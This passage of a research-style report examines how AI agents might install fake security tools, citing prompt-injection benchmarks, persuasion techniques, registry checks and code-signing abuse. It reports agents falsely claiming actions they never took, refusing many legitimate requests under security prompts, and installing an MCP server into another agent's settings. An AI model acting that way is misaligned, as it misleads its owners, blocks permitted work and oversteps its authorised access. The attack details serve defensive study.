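Real instructions mix changing settings with installing software. SlowMist's guide is mostly about settings and rules, but the agent also installs a nightly script. A vague request such as "make yourself secure" leaves the agent to decide whether it needs new software.

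### A simple model of the risk

Before a fake tool from a registry can compromise an agent, the agent has to search for a tool, meet a malicious one, choose it and run it. The overall risk is the product of four probabilities:

chance of compromise = *s* × *m* × *c* × *r*

Here *s* is the chance that the agent searches for a tool, *m* is the chance that the search turns up a malicious one, *c* is the chance that the agent then chooses the malicious tool, and *r* is the chance that it runs the tool it has chosen.

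The numbers below are invented to show how the factors combine, except for *m*, which has some basis in data. If 0.2% of skills are malicious, roughly the rate in the larger studies of several registries, ten randomly chosen results will include at least one malicious skill about 2% of the time.

| Instruction | *s* | *m* | *c* | *r* | Compromises per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 10% | 2% | 30% | 60% | 3.6 |
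| Check your settings | 2% | 2% | 30% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Find and install a tool of any kind | 95% | 2% | 30% | 60% | 34 |
| Find and install a scanner, with extra care | 95% | 2% | 15% | 10% | 2.9 |

In this example, an agent told to install something is 9.5 times as exposed as an agent with an ordinary task, entirely because it is more likely to search. A request for a calendar skill would have the same effect. Asking for security in particular affects exposure only if it changes one of the other factors.

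The instruction could move *m* in either direction. Fake security tools seem to be a small minority of malicious skills, so a search for a scanner might return fewer malicious results than a search for a cryptocurrency trading tool. But that depends on the share of scanners that are fake, which nobody seems to have measured. The state of the registry may matter more than the instruction. In Koi's first audit of ClawHub, 11.9% of skills were malicious. At that rate, ten random results would include at least one malicious skill 72% of the time, and the 34 compromises in the third row would become about 1,230.

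The effect on *c* is probably modest, because in Saha and colleagues' experiment, claims about security made agents somewhat more likely to choose a skill, but boasts had a larger effect.

The effect on *r* is the hardest to guess. An agent thinking about security might read a tool's code and refuse to run it, or it might let a scanner do things it would question in another tool. In the last row of the table, extra care more than offsets the added risk of searching.

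A fake alarm can name the tool to install, which lets it skip a step in the model. Suppose an agent acts on half the fake alarms it meets, accepts the suggested tool in half of those cases, and runs 40% of the tools it accepts. One fake alarm in ten would then succeed (0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, where the 1 represents the skipped step). The total risk would depend on how many fake alarms the agent met.

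The model leaves out attacks that don't need a fake tool, such as a malicious instruction in an email. A real scanner might prevent some of those, which would be a reason to look for one.

### How agents respond to alarms and official language

*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 120 test cases in five settings: software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and DevOps (running an organization's computer systems). In each setting, eight cases placed malicious content in a skill file, eight in an email and eight on a web page. The user made ordinary requests over up to 64 turns of conversation, and the agent met the malicious content about three-quarters of the way through. The researchers ran each case three times per model, used the majority result, and report 2,520 runs in total.

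The table shows attack success rates on OpenClaw.

| Channel | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill files | 55.0% | 72.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| Email | 45.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| Web pages | 20.0% | 37.5% | 45.0% | 52.5% | 60.0% |
| All | 40.0% | 55.0% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 75.0% |

Skill files were the most effective channel on every model, which suggests that a fake scanner would be dangerous once an agent had loaded it. But the malicious files were already in the agent's workspace, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent would install them. The ranking of channels also changed with the agent program. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran on Nanobot, an alternative to OpenClaw, email attacks succeeded more often than skill files (62.5% against 50.0%). That comparison is less certain because the percentages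 for the additional programs appear to be based on 72 cases each rather than 120.

Some of the web attacks were false alarms. Fabricated regulatory alerts, such as a notice that a payment was on hold because of sanctions, worked on Gemini. They presented the agent's correct data as a compliance risk, so the agent didn't have to accept different data. Web dashboards that only showed altered data failed on every model because the agents preferred the values in their local files. Only high-severity alerts worked, and showing alerts on every dashboard at once made the agent suspicious. An alert's phrasing also affected whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked it against other sources, though that comparison involved only three cases.

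An agent that rejects false data may therefore still act on a false warning, as victims of rogue antivirus did. But nobody in these tests had asked the agent to secure itself, and such a request could make it either more likely to act on false warnings or more careful.

In another of Wei and colleagues' cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a malicious script without inspecting it when the script had replaced a familiar file, but read and refused an equivalent script that arrived as a new file. This gives some reason for optimism, because a newly downloaded scanner would also be a new file. But a malicious update to a scanner the agent already used, like the hijacked release of Trivy, might get less scrutiny.

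Official-sounding language has had mixed results in other experiments. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) put persuasive messages on copies of six popular websites and counted how often agents clicked a malicious button or link. Each of six models faced 630 combinations of task and message. The attacks succeeded in 25% of runs overall, ranging from 13% on GPT-5 to 43% on DeepSeek-R1.

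The messages used seven techniques known to work on people, including appeals to authority, such as a notice posing as official policy. Authority accounted for more successful attacks than any other technique on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Across all the models, social proof (claims that other people have done the same thing) and consistency accounted for the most, at about 18% each, compared with the 14% expected if all seven techniques worked equally well. Messages that referred to the agent's current task could be several times as effective as generic ones. A false malware warning might therefore work better on an agent already looking for malware, although the researchers didn't test that.

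A public competition gives less reason to think that alarms work especially well. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attempts that claimed urgency succeeded 3.3% of the time, and those that impersonated an authority or the user succeeded 3.4% of the time. Fake errors with a recovery procedure, probably the closest match to a fake virus alert, succeeded 3.7% of the time. Success rates across the 27 strategies ranged from 1.6% to 4.3%.

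This wasn't a controlled comparison. Participants chose their own targets and combined about four strategies per attempt, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Most attacks also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer, a stricter standard than in the other experiments. Still, if claims of urgency worked far better than the other strategies, the difference would probably have appeared in 64,000 attempts.

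Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied the style of a malicious instruction while keeping the requested action the same. GPT-4o-mini faced 20 scenarios in each style:

| Style | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Helpful | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Authority | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| New role for the agent | 15 of 20 (75%) |

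Rashidi reported that the range from 25% to 75% wasn't statistically significant, but the study compared each style only with the authority style. Comparing the two extremes directly gives a p-value of about 0.004, or 0.02 after correcting for the six possible pairs. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if style had no effect.) Style probably did matter for this model. The comparison most relevant to alarms, authority against neutral, gave a p-value of 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack in the authority style, partly because it often answered without using any tools.

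Most of the models in these experiments have since been replaced, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Newer models can be much more resistant. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

### Security instructions can make agents more careful

Results from November 2026 suggest that a security instruction can greatly reduce some attacks. In *SEA* (2026), He, Han and colleagues had an AI attacker chat with agents that controlled simulated payment, shopping and other accounts. The attacker posed as someone the user might trust and asked for money or passwords. On the Chinese-language tasks, these attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time against GPT-6, the lowest rate among the 11 models without added protection.

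The researchers then added safety instructions to the system prompts of two models. On GPT-5.4, the success rate fell from 18.1% to 0.6%, or from about 29 of the 160 tasks to one. On GLM-5, it fell from 61.8% to 36.9%.

The safety instructions had drawbacks. GPT-5.4 refused 55% of legitimate requests with them, up from 45% without. GLM-5 falsely claimed to have taken actions, such as calling the police, 221 times with the instructions and 187 times without. An agent that claimed to have scanned a skill without doing so would give its owner the same false comfort as a fake scanner. The instructions also gave much weaker protection when the attacker added prompt injection. Attacks on GPT-5.4 then succeeded 45.0% of the time with the instructions and 68.8% without.

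Excessive refusal was also the main drawback of security-first prompts in a large study of phishing. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models on the same 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, under ten different prompts. With a minimal prompt, the models missed an average of 43% of the phishing emails and blocked 23% of the legitimate ones. A prompt that put security first cut the missed phishing to 7% but raised the share of legitimate emails blocked to 57%. An agent that was equally suspicious of software would reject many real scanners as well as many fake ones.

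Litvak also tested whether the instruction's placement matters. On Gemini 3 Flash, a security-minded request in the user's message raised the share of phishing emails caught from 53% to 67%. A security instruction in the system prompt instead raised it to 98.5%, and using both raised it to 86%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern. If the same holds for installing software, an agent may be less cautious when its owner types "secure yourself" once than when its owner sets a standing rule.

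A rule that relies on one sign of safety can also backfire. Some of Litvak's prompts told the models to check whether the sender's web domain matched the link's. These prompts worked well on ordinary phishing, but their detection rate fell by up to half when the attacker used the same domain for both, even though the models followed the rule correctly. An agent told to prefer tools that passed a security review could make a similar mistake if the only evidence of the review was the seller's own description.

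Instructions that specify what to inspect seem more promising. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) compared warning labels attached to a tool's description, with 60 runs for each. With a meaningless label, 96.7% of the attacks got through. A short security label reduced this only to 86.7%, because the agent read the tool's description but not its code. A longer label that required the agent to inspect the code and refuse by default cut the rate to 10.0%. The meaningless label was as long as the longer security label, so length doesn't explain the difference between them.

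The same experiment complicates Litvak's finding about placement. The detailed warning worked best in the user's message, where one attack in 60 got through, compared with eight in 60 when the warning was in the system prompt. The best place for a security instruction may therefore depend on the task and the model.

A real security skill can also help. *SkillShield* (2026) describes skills that keep security advice in a coding agent's prompt while it works. These skills reduced harmful actions across six models and led to only one refusal in 731 harmless tasks. But the researchers supplied the skills, so the agent didn't have to tell a real one from a fake.

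An agent may also become more careful by chance. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a test in which an agent came across a skill called SandyClaw, grew more cautious, and recognized a likely prompt injection before opening the malicious content. The agent never repeated this behavior in similar tests. In another test, an agent running on a program called Pi was asked to install a malicious MCP server. Pi doesn't support such servers, so the agent added the server to the settings of Claude Code, a different agent on the same computer. An agent trying to complete an installation can evidently expose other agents on the same computer.

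### An experiment that could settle the question

The tests in *AutoRedClaw* come close to measuring the right outcome. Li and colleagues checked the agent's installed skills for a new malicious one instead of relying on the agent's account of what it had done. But they didn't set out to compare requests for security with other requests.

A direct test could vary two things: what the agent has to do and how the malicious tool presents itself. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) uses a similar two-by-two design to study security labels and forged messages. For fake security tools, the four groups would be:

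| | Tool presented as a scanner | Tool presented as a report writer |
|---|---|---|
| "Make sure you are secure" | Fits the task | Doesn't fit |
| "Prepare the weekly report" | Doesn't fit | Fits the task |

The agent would work in a sandbox with a private registry that also contained several harmless scanners and report writers. The test tool would be identical in all four groups except for its name and description. Its harmless payload would only signal the researchers when the agent ran it. The two instructions should be about equally long, and neither should tell the agent to install anything. The researchers would record whether the agent searched for a tool, installed the test tool, read its code first and ran it. These records would give an estimate for each factor in the model.

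Agents would probably install a tool more often if it fit their task, whatever the task. The most informative comparison is therefore between the two groups offered a tool that fits their task. If agents installed the fake scanner more often than the fake report writer, asking for security would carry an extra risk. The group asked to prepare a report but offered a scanner would show whether agents install protection that nobody requested.

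Rashidi gives a standard formula for the number of runs needed in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the installation rates the researchers expect in the two groups. The values 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If agents installed the fake report writer in 20% of runs and the fake scanner in 30%, the calculation would be:

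*n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 291

Four groups would need 1,164 runs per model. With 20 runs per group, as in Rashidi's framing study, even a fairly large effect could easily go unnoticed.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Repeating one scenario gives less information than using many scenarios, because an agent that falls for an attack once is likely to do so again. If the researchers ran each scenario five times and the results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.3, they would need 2.2 times as many runs, or about 640 per group. Using 291 different scenarios per group, once each, would avoid the need for extra runs.

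The experiment shouldn't be too expensive. Rashidi's 460 trials cost less than 36 cents in total, although agents that search a registry and install software would use far more computing. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on several agent programs, because Wei and colleagues got different results when they ran the same model in different programs.

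## Can a registry keep fake security tools out?

A registry can keep out known malware and obvious copies of other people's products. A security tool that does nothing is harder to catch, because registries mostly check whether a package looks harmful and rarely check whether it protects anyone. A tool that turns malicious after approval is also harder to catch.

### What a registry can check

| Check | What it can stop | What it can miss |
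|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Uploads in another company's name | A fake tool from an invented company |
| Account age | Mass uploads from new accounts | A patient attacker, or a stolen account |
| Name similarity | Near-copies of well-known names | A new or generic name |
| File types | Programs hidden in the package | Harmful written instructions |
| Automated scans | Known malware and suspicious code | A tool that does nothing |
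| Human review | Claims that don't fit the files | Changes made after the review |
| Removal after publication | Further downloads | Copies already installed |

Publisher verification shows who controls an account, which helps mainly against impersonation. GitHub's requirements include a complete profile, two-factor login and a verified web domain, according to *Applying for publisher verification for your organization*. An attacker couldn't easily verify Avast's domain, but could invent a security company and buy a domain for it.

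A minimum account age slows people who need a new account after a ban. Yuan and colleagues put ClawHub's minimum at a week, while an undated user guide on ClawHub gives 14 days. Neither is much of an obstacle to someone who plans ahead.

A publisher's record can still reveal things that a file scan can't. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026), a study by staff of OpenClaw and the chipmaker NVIDIA, examined 67,453 skills. ClawHub's automated review had judged 206 of them malicious. In 50 of those cases, none of the three scanners had flagged the skill, and the verdict rested on its origin, metadata and moderation history. An AI model gave these verdicts, so some may be wrong.

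Users add little scrutiny. Xiong and Zhang found in *After the Party* (2026) that 78% of 65,175 ClawHub listings had neither a star nor a comment.

Registries can be slow to remove malicious skills. Snyk's report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills, 8 of which were still on ClawHub when it was published. Unit 42 describes another skill that people could still download in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had publicly identified it as malicious in March. OpenClaw deleted the skill and banned its publisher after Unit 42 reported it. A fake scanner that does nothing might stay up longer, since it gives users little reason to complain.

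### Two app-store failures

In 2014 an app called Virus Shield, which contained no malware, reached the top of Google Play's paid chart. It cost $3.99, had more than 10,000 downloads and averaged 4.7 stars out of 5. Then the website Android Police examined its code and found that tapping the app's button only changed an X into a check mark. Google removed the app and refunded the buyers. The developer said he had uploaded the wrong version by mistake.

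A malware scan of Virus Shield had nothing to find, and buyers who couldn't see its work rated it highly anyway.

Adware Doctor got into the Mac App Store, a stricter store where Apple reviews apps before they appear and limits which files they can open. It was one of the store's best-selling paid apps in September 2018, when the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that it was collecting users' browsing histories and sending them to a server in China. The app had asked for access to the user's home folder, which is an ordinary request from a malware scanner.

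Researchers had alerted Apple to Adware Doctor about a month earlier, but Apple removed the app only after they went public. Apple had already taken it down once, when it was called Adware Medic, almost the same name as a genuine program. It then came back as Adware Doctor.

Testing Virus Shield on a known piece of malware would have exposed it in minutes. Adware Doctor might have passed that test, and catching it required someone to look at what it sent over the internet.

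### How Windows admits antivirus products

Microsoft has a stricter process for registering antivirus products with Windows Security Center, the component that keeps track of a computer's protection. The company behind the product must belong to the Microsoft Virus Initiative, a membership program for established security vendors, and the product must have recently passed tests by an independent laboratory. Since 2025, members have also had to release updates in stages, so that a bad one doesn't reach every customer at once.

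Anyone can still write a Windows program and call it an antivirus. Microsoft restricts only the registration, which triggers the automatic handover from Windows' own antivirus. An unregistered fake can't trigger that handover, though it can still frighten its user.

In 2025 a researcher's tool called Defendnot registered an antivirus product that didn't exist, so Windows turned off Microsoft Defender. The tool needed administrator rights, which not every downloaded program has, but Microsoft's vetting of vendors didn't stop it once it had them.

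### What agent registries do now

ClawHub has added checks several times since the ClawHavoc campaign. In February 2026 it began sending skills to VirusTotal. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub automatically approved skills with a "benign" verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. In June, OpenClaw announced that it had added NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risks in a skill's instructions as well as its code. Each skill also got a "Skill Card" with details of who published it and what it can do.

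By late 2026, a new release stayed out of search results and couldn't be installed until it passed automated checks, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now lists SkillSpector, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and ClawHub's own AI review, called ClawScan. An earlier version listed VirusTotal instead of Tencent's scanner. ClawScan compares what a skill claims to do with the access it requests and the files it contains. A "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, but OpenClaw warns that this is no guarantee.

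Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* notes that ClawHub also excludes compiled programs and archives, which rules out many attacks with little inconvenience to honest developers. Users can report listings for impersonation or misleading descriptions. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says suspicious publishers receive automatic warnings, which can lead to a ban.

The registry skills.sh, run by the web-hosting company Vercel, shows scan results from its outside partners Gen, Socket and Snyk. Its skills come from ordinary code repositories, with fewer limits on file types than on ClawHub.

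The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, has a narrower role. It holds descriptions of MCP servers and links to their packages, which sit in other registries such as npm. Publishers must prove they control a GitHub account or web domain before using a name based on it. By design, the registry leaves scanning to the package registries and other catalogs that build on its data. So an agent can learn from a listing who published a server, but shouldn't assume anyone has inspected the code.

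Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, maintains a separate, more selective MCP catalog. Docker ties each server it builds to a specific version of the source code, uses AI to review updates, and labels official servers differently from community ones.

### How accurate are the scanners?

Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers with security experience judge 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers flagged any skill that warranted a closer look by a person, which is a much broader standard than being malicious. The table compares their judgments with the results from the three scanners ClawHub was using in June.

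| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of its flags the reviewers agreed with | Share of acceptable skills it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI review | 61% | 67% | 19% |
| Code-pattern scan | 22% | 75% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 15% |

Even among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers found a concern in about 24%. These rates apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to archived copies, so they may not hold for the whole registry.

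Scanners do better at finding known malware, though the results vary widely. *MalSkills* compared its own system with five others on 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills. Cisco's scanner caught 96% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless ones. MalSkills caught 92% and wrongly flagged 5%. Another scanner, Nova-Proximity, caught 4% and wrongly flagged 25%, so in this test it was more likely to flag a harmless skill than a malicious one.

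A scanner that does well on benchmarks may do worse on skills from real registries. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores of 0.905 and 0.966 for its scanner on two benchmarks. F1 combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. On malicious skills collected from real registries, the score fell to 0.807.

Combining scanners is hard because they rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues found that 82% of flagged skills had a flag from only one of the three scanners, and just 468 skills had flags from all three. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills but only 7% of those ClawHub judged malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 73% of the malicious ones. SkillSpector mostly warns about how much power a skill has, and many legitimate skills have a lot. A registry that blocked only the skills all three scanners flagged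 would let most malicious ones through.

Flag rates also vary widely between studies. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that VirusTotal flagged 36% of ClawHub skills, while Koc and colleagues report 8%, based on a late-May snapshot. The studies may have counted different results as flags.

Researchers at Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, got malicious skills past the scanners used by ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh. They recommend that organizations avoid public skill registries for sensitive work and choose from small collections reviewed by people they trust. A curated collection can exclude a fake scanner because nobody has vouched for it. But it will contain far fewer tools, and its users depend on the curators' judgment.

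### Why most flagged skills are harmless

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Suppose that these were all the malicious skills there were, and that a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

- Malicious skills flagged: 157 × 0.95 ≈ 149
- Harmless skills flagged: 98,223 × 0.05 ≈ 4,911
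- Share of flagged skills that are malicious: 149 / (149 + 4,911) ≈ 2.9%

Only about 3 in 100 flagged skills are malicious. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 5,060 flagged skills would take one person about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks.

A clean result would be more informative. About 8 of the roughly 93,000 skills the scanner cleared would be malicious, or roughly 1 in 12,000, compared with 1 in 627 before the scan. But this assumes that attackers don't test their skills against the scanner first, and an attacker who can do so will upload only those that pass.

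The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. Koi's first audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. The same scanner would have flagged about 324 of them and 126 harmless skills, so 72% of its flags would have been correct.

The assumed 5% may be too pessimistic for a good scanner. MalSkills searched seven registries and flagged 620 skills, of which at most 220 were harmless. That is about 0.15% of all the skills it examined, far below its 5% error rate on the benchmark. The benchmark's harmless skills may have been unusually hard to judge, because they were popular ones and the false alarms came mainly from skills with setup steps and automated tasks. Nobody knows how many malicious skills MalSkills missed.

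### Why genuine security tools set off alarms

A scanner that searches for suspicious text usually contains a list of that text, so it can flag itself. Skill Defender did this, with 20 findings in its own files. It reported nothing in the malicious test skill, which Snyk had built to send the computer's name to an outside server, because that skill's code didn't match anything on the list.

Skill Defender isn't unusual. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* examined the five skills that each of eight scanners rated most dangerous, 40 results in all. AI agents judged that none of the skills were malicious. Twelve of the 40 results were security tools, including all five from one scanner, Caterpillar. The benchmark used only the scanners' pattern matching, without the AI analysis some of them offer. Scanners with AI analysis may be better at distinguishing a description of an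 attack from an actual attack.

Some cases are still hard to settle. Agent Tinman, which Snyk considers a legitimate security project, had a VirusTotal detection and contained phrases typical of prompt injection. ClawHub rated it suspicious and left the final decision to a human reviewer.

False alarms are therefore probably a bigger problem for security tools than for other skills. For illustration, suppose a registry has 1,000 security skills, of which 2 are malicious, and its scanner wrongly flags half of the genuine ones. It would flag 499 genuine tools and at most 2 malicious ones. Blocking every flagged skill would remove half the genuine security tools, while a fake scanner that only printed "no threats found" might well pass.

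### What can change after the review

The instructions a registry reviews may differ from the ones an agent later follows. In June 2026 the security company AIR demonstrated this with brand-landingpage, a skill for building web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. The skill sent agents to an outside page for setup instructions. During the review, the page led to Google's real documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to give agents instructions to download and run a script. The script was harmless and collected only the user's email address.

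AIR also gave the skill a reputation it hadn't earned. It submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, whose maintainers accepted it after a few days, and advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the submission on GitHub and found the skill file still online in September, so the gap AIR exploited is well documented. But the figure of 26,000 agents comes only from AIR, which Constantin points out was launching its own skill marketplace.

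Daily rescans wouldn't have caught the change, because the files in the skill stayed the same. In some distribution systems, the files can change too. Red Hat (2026) warns that anyone who reinstalls a Claude Code plug-in gets whatever is in its repository at that moment, with no check that it matches an earlier version. Tying each listing to an exact version, as Docker does, prevents this, but outside pages can still change.

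A registry could ban skills that take instructions or code from outside. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found such dependencies in 2.9% of ClawHub skills and 21% of the malicious ones they had confirmed, so a ban would affect fairly few honest developers. It would affect real scanners, though, because they need new threat lists. The researchers advise developers to put everything in the package and let the registry handle updates. A scanner could do this by publishing each new threat list as a new version, which the registry would check like any other release. If scanners updated this way, SkillGuard's excuse about "updating definitions" would look suspicious.

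### Should security tools need special admission?

ClawHub has a security category, but publishers choose it for themselves. They can't use certain words as topic labels, including "verified", "trusted" and "audited". The published rule covers only topics, so a publisher can presumably still write "trusted by cybersecurity teams" in the description. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, this kind of claim made agents more likely to choose a skill. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* covers how publishers represent their listings, so ClawHub has grounds to remove a fake scanner, but only once someone notices that it doesn't scan.

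A stricter category for security tools could borrow from Windows. The registry would verify the publisher, test each tool on malicious and harmless skills its developer hadn't seen, and review every update. The test would have exposed Virus Shield and probably Skill Defender's weaknesses. It would be less reliable against a tool like Adware Doctor, or against attackers who added malware to a working open-source scanner.

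Attackers could also avoid the category by calling their tool something else. The updaters in ClawHavoc, for example, might have escaped a rule about scanners, so the registry would have to decide from a tool's description whether it promises protection. This seems feasible, because ClawHub already uses an AI model to categorize plug-ins whose publishers don't choose a category, but some cases would be borderline.

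Small developers would bear much of the cost. If a registry had 500 security tools that each released one update a month, and each review took two hours, it would need about six full-time reviewers. Charging developers for these reviews would drive out many volunteers who give their scanners away. Waiting for approval would also hurt users, because scanners can't detect the newest threats until they're updated.

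Larger security companies could afford the fees, and some would have a conflict of interest. Snyk already scans skills for skills.sh and sells its own scanner. If such companies also decided which security tools to admit, they would be judging their competitors.

Restricting the label and its privileges, as Microsoft does, would probably be a better compromise than restricting publication. Anyone could still publish a scanner, but the registry would mark it as untested and leave it out when agents search for security tools. Only an admitted tool could take over the installation of other skills. The registry could run a standard test for free and let individuals verify their identity without forming a company. New developers would still be less visible until their tools passed.

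None of this would help an agent that installs a scanner directly from a code repository, as the FakeGit attackers hoped agents would, because the agent would never see the registry's label.

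## What does a signature prove about a security tool?

A valid signature shows which key was used to sign a file and that the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the key's owner is honest, that the tool detects anything, or that an agent can safely follow the tool's instructions. But unlike a registry's label, a signature comes with the file, so an agent that downloads a scanner straight from a code repository can still check the signature.

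### How code signing works

Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, in *Certified Malware* (2017), describe the process on Windows:

1. The publisher creates a pair of keys. The private key stays secret, and anyone may have the public one.
2. A certificate authority, a company that checks publishers' identities, issues a certificate linking the publisher's name to the public key.
3. The publisher runs the finished program through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash.
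4. The publisher signs the hash with the private key and attaches the signature and certificate to the program.
5. A timestamping service can add a signed record of the date, so that the signature stays valid after the certificate expires.
6. The user's computer hashes the file again, checks the signature against that hash, and checks that the certificate leads back to an authority it trusts.

None of these steps involves running the program to see what it does. A signed copy of Virus Shield, the app that only changed an X into a check mark, would pass all of them. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that industry rules bar certificate authorities from issuing certificates for signing suspect code. But the authority checks the applicant, who may not have written the program yet.

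A signature still helps someone who sells fake protection. Windows displays a verified publisher's name when a program requests administrator rights, and some antivirus products apply less scrutiny to signed files.

### Rogue antivirus with valid signatures

Makers of rogue antivirus got their signatures by buying certificates and by stealing them. Microsoft's *Be a real security pro*, from 2013, describes a rogue antivirus family called FakePav that came back after more than a year. Its files, previously unsigned, now had valid signatures. After a few days its makers switched to a second certificate, in the same name but from a different authority. At the time, most signed malware used certificates its makers had bought from authorities that didn't know how they would be used.

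Another rogue product, Antivirus Security Pro, carried signatures made with credentials stolen from at least twelve software developers. A user who checked the publisher would have found the name of a real developer who had nothing to do with the program. One of the certificates was three days old when Microsoft began seeing malware signed with it, which suggests that the thieves were regularly stealing new ones. Some versions of a password stealer called Fareit could copy certificates and private keys from infected computers. Fareit also sometimes installed rogue antivirus from the same family as Antivirus Security Pro, so attackers could have used a key stolen from one infected developer to sign the software for the next round of infections.

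In *Certified Malware*, Kim and colleagues found 189 malware samples with correct signatures, made with 111 certificates, and worked out how the attackers had probably obtained each certificate.

| Probable source of the signature | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Stolen or otherwise compromised key | 72 |
| Certificate issued to someone impersonating a real company or person | 22 |
| Certificate issued to a shell company | 5 |
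| Developer's computer infected, so that it signed malware unknowingly | 3 |
| Unclear | 9 |

The samples included two families of fake antivirus, Smartfortress and Onescan, and each used more than one certificate. The researchers counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it, so the study is better evidence of how malware gets signed than of how often it is signed. They also left out adware and other "potentially unwanted programs", a category that could include useless repair software. A registered company like Reimage wouldn't have needed to steal a key, since it could have applied for a certificate in its own name.

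Certificates were also sold on the black market. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) cites prices of $350 to $1,000 for an ordinary code-signing certificate and $1,600 to $3,000 for a type that requires stricter identity checks. At the average price AV1 charged for its fake antivirus in 2010, 17 sales would have covered a $1,000 certificate.

### Why revocation often comes too late

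An authority that learns of an abused certificate can revoke it by adding it to a public list that computers download, or by marking it as revoked on a server that they can query about individual certificates. Timestamps make this harder because the authority also has to choose the date from which the revocation applies. Signatures with an earlier timestamp stay valid.

Suppose a thief steals a developer's key on March 1 and uses it to sign and timestamp a fake scanner on March 10. The certificate authority learns of the theft on June 1. If the authority makes the revocation effective from June 1, the fake scanner still passes the signature check. If it chooses March 1, the fake scanner fails, but so does every genuine program the developer has signed with that key since then. The authority may not know when the theft happened, and an early date can break software that many people use.

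Certificate authorities took an average of 171.4 days to revoke a compromised certificate after malware signed with it appeared, according to *The Broken Shield*. They also set the wrong revocation date for 62 certificates, which left 402 malware samples with valid signatures. AV1 took in its $11.3 million in about three months, so a similar business could have opened and closed within the average revocation delay.

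Some revocations were much faster. Bitdefender described a certificate that the issuing authority revoked soon after someone misused it to sign rogue antivirus, though hundreds of signed copies were already in circulation. The makers of another fake antivirus didn't timestamp their files, and Bitdefender thought this was because they expected to lose the certificate soon.

In the newest data, Zhao and colleagues identified 11,797 certificates used to sign malware, of which authorities had revoked only 2,072 (17.6%). The rate in *Certified Malware* was 24% (27 of 111), but the two samples are too different to show that revocation has become rarer.

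Some certificates can no longer be revoked. An authority has to sign its revocation notices, and Windows by default expects it to use the same intermediate certificate that it used to issue the abused one. Once that intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy the key it needs to sign the notice. Zhao and colleagues call the abused certificates left in this state "ghost certificates", and they counted 3,789 among the 9,725 abused certificates that authorities hadn't revoked. An agent should reject a scanner with a revoked certificate, but it can't infer much from the absence of a revocation.

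### A genuine signature beside a malicious file

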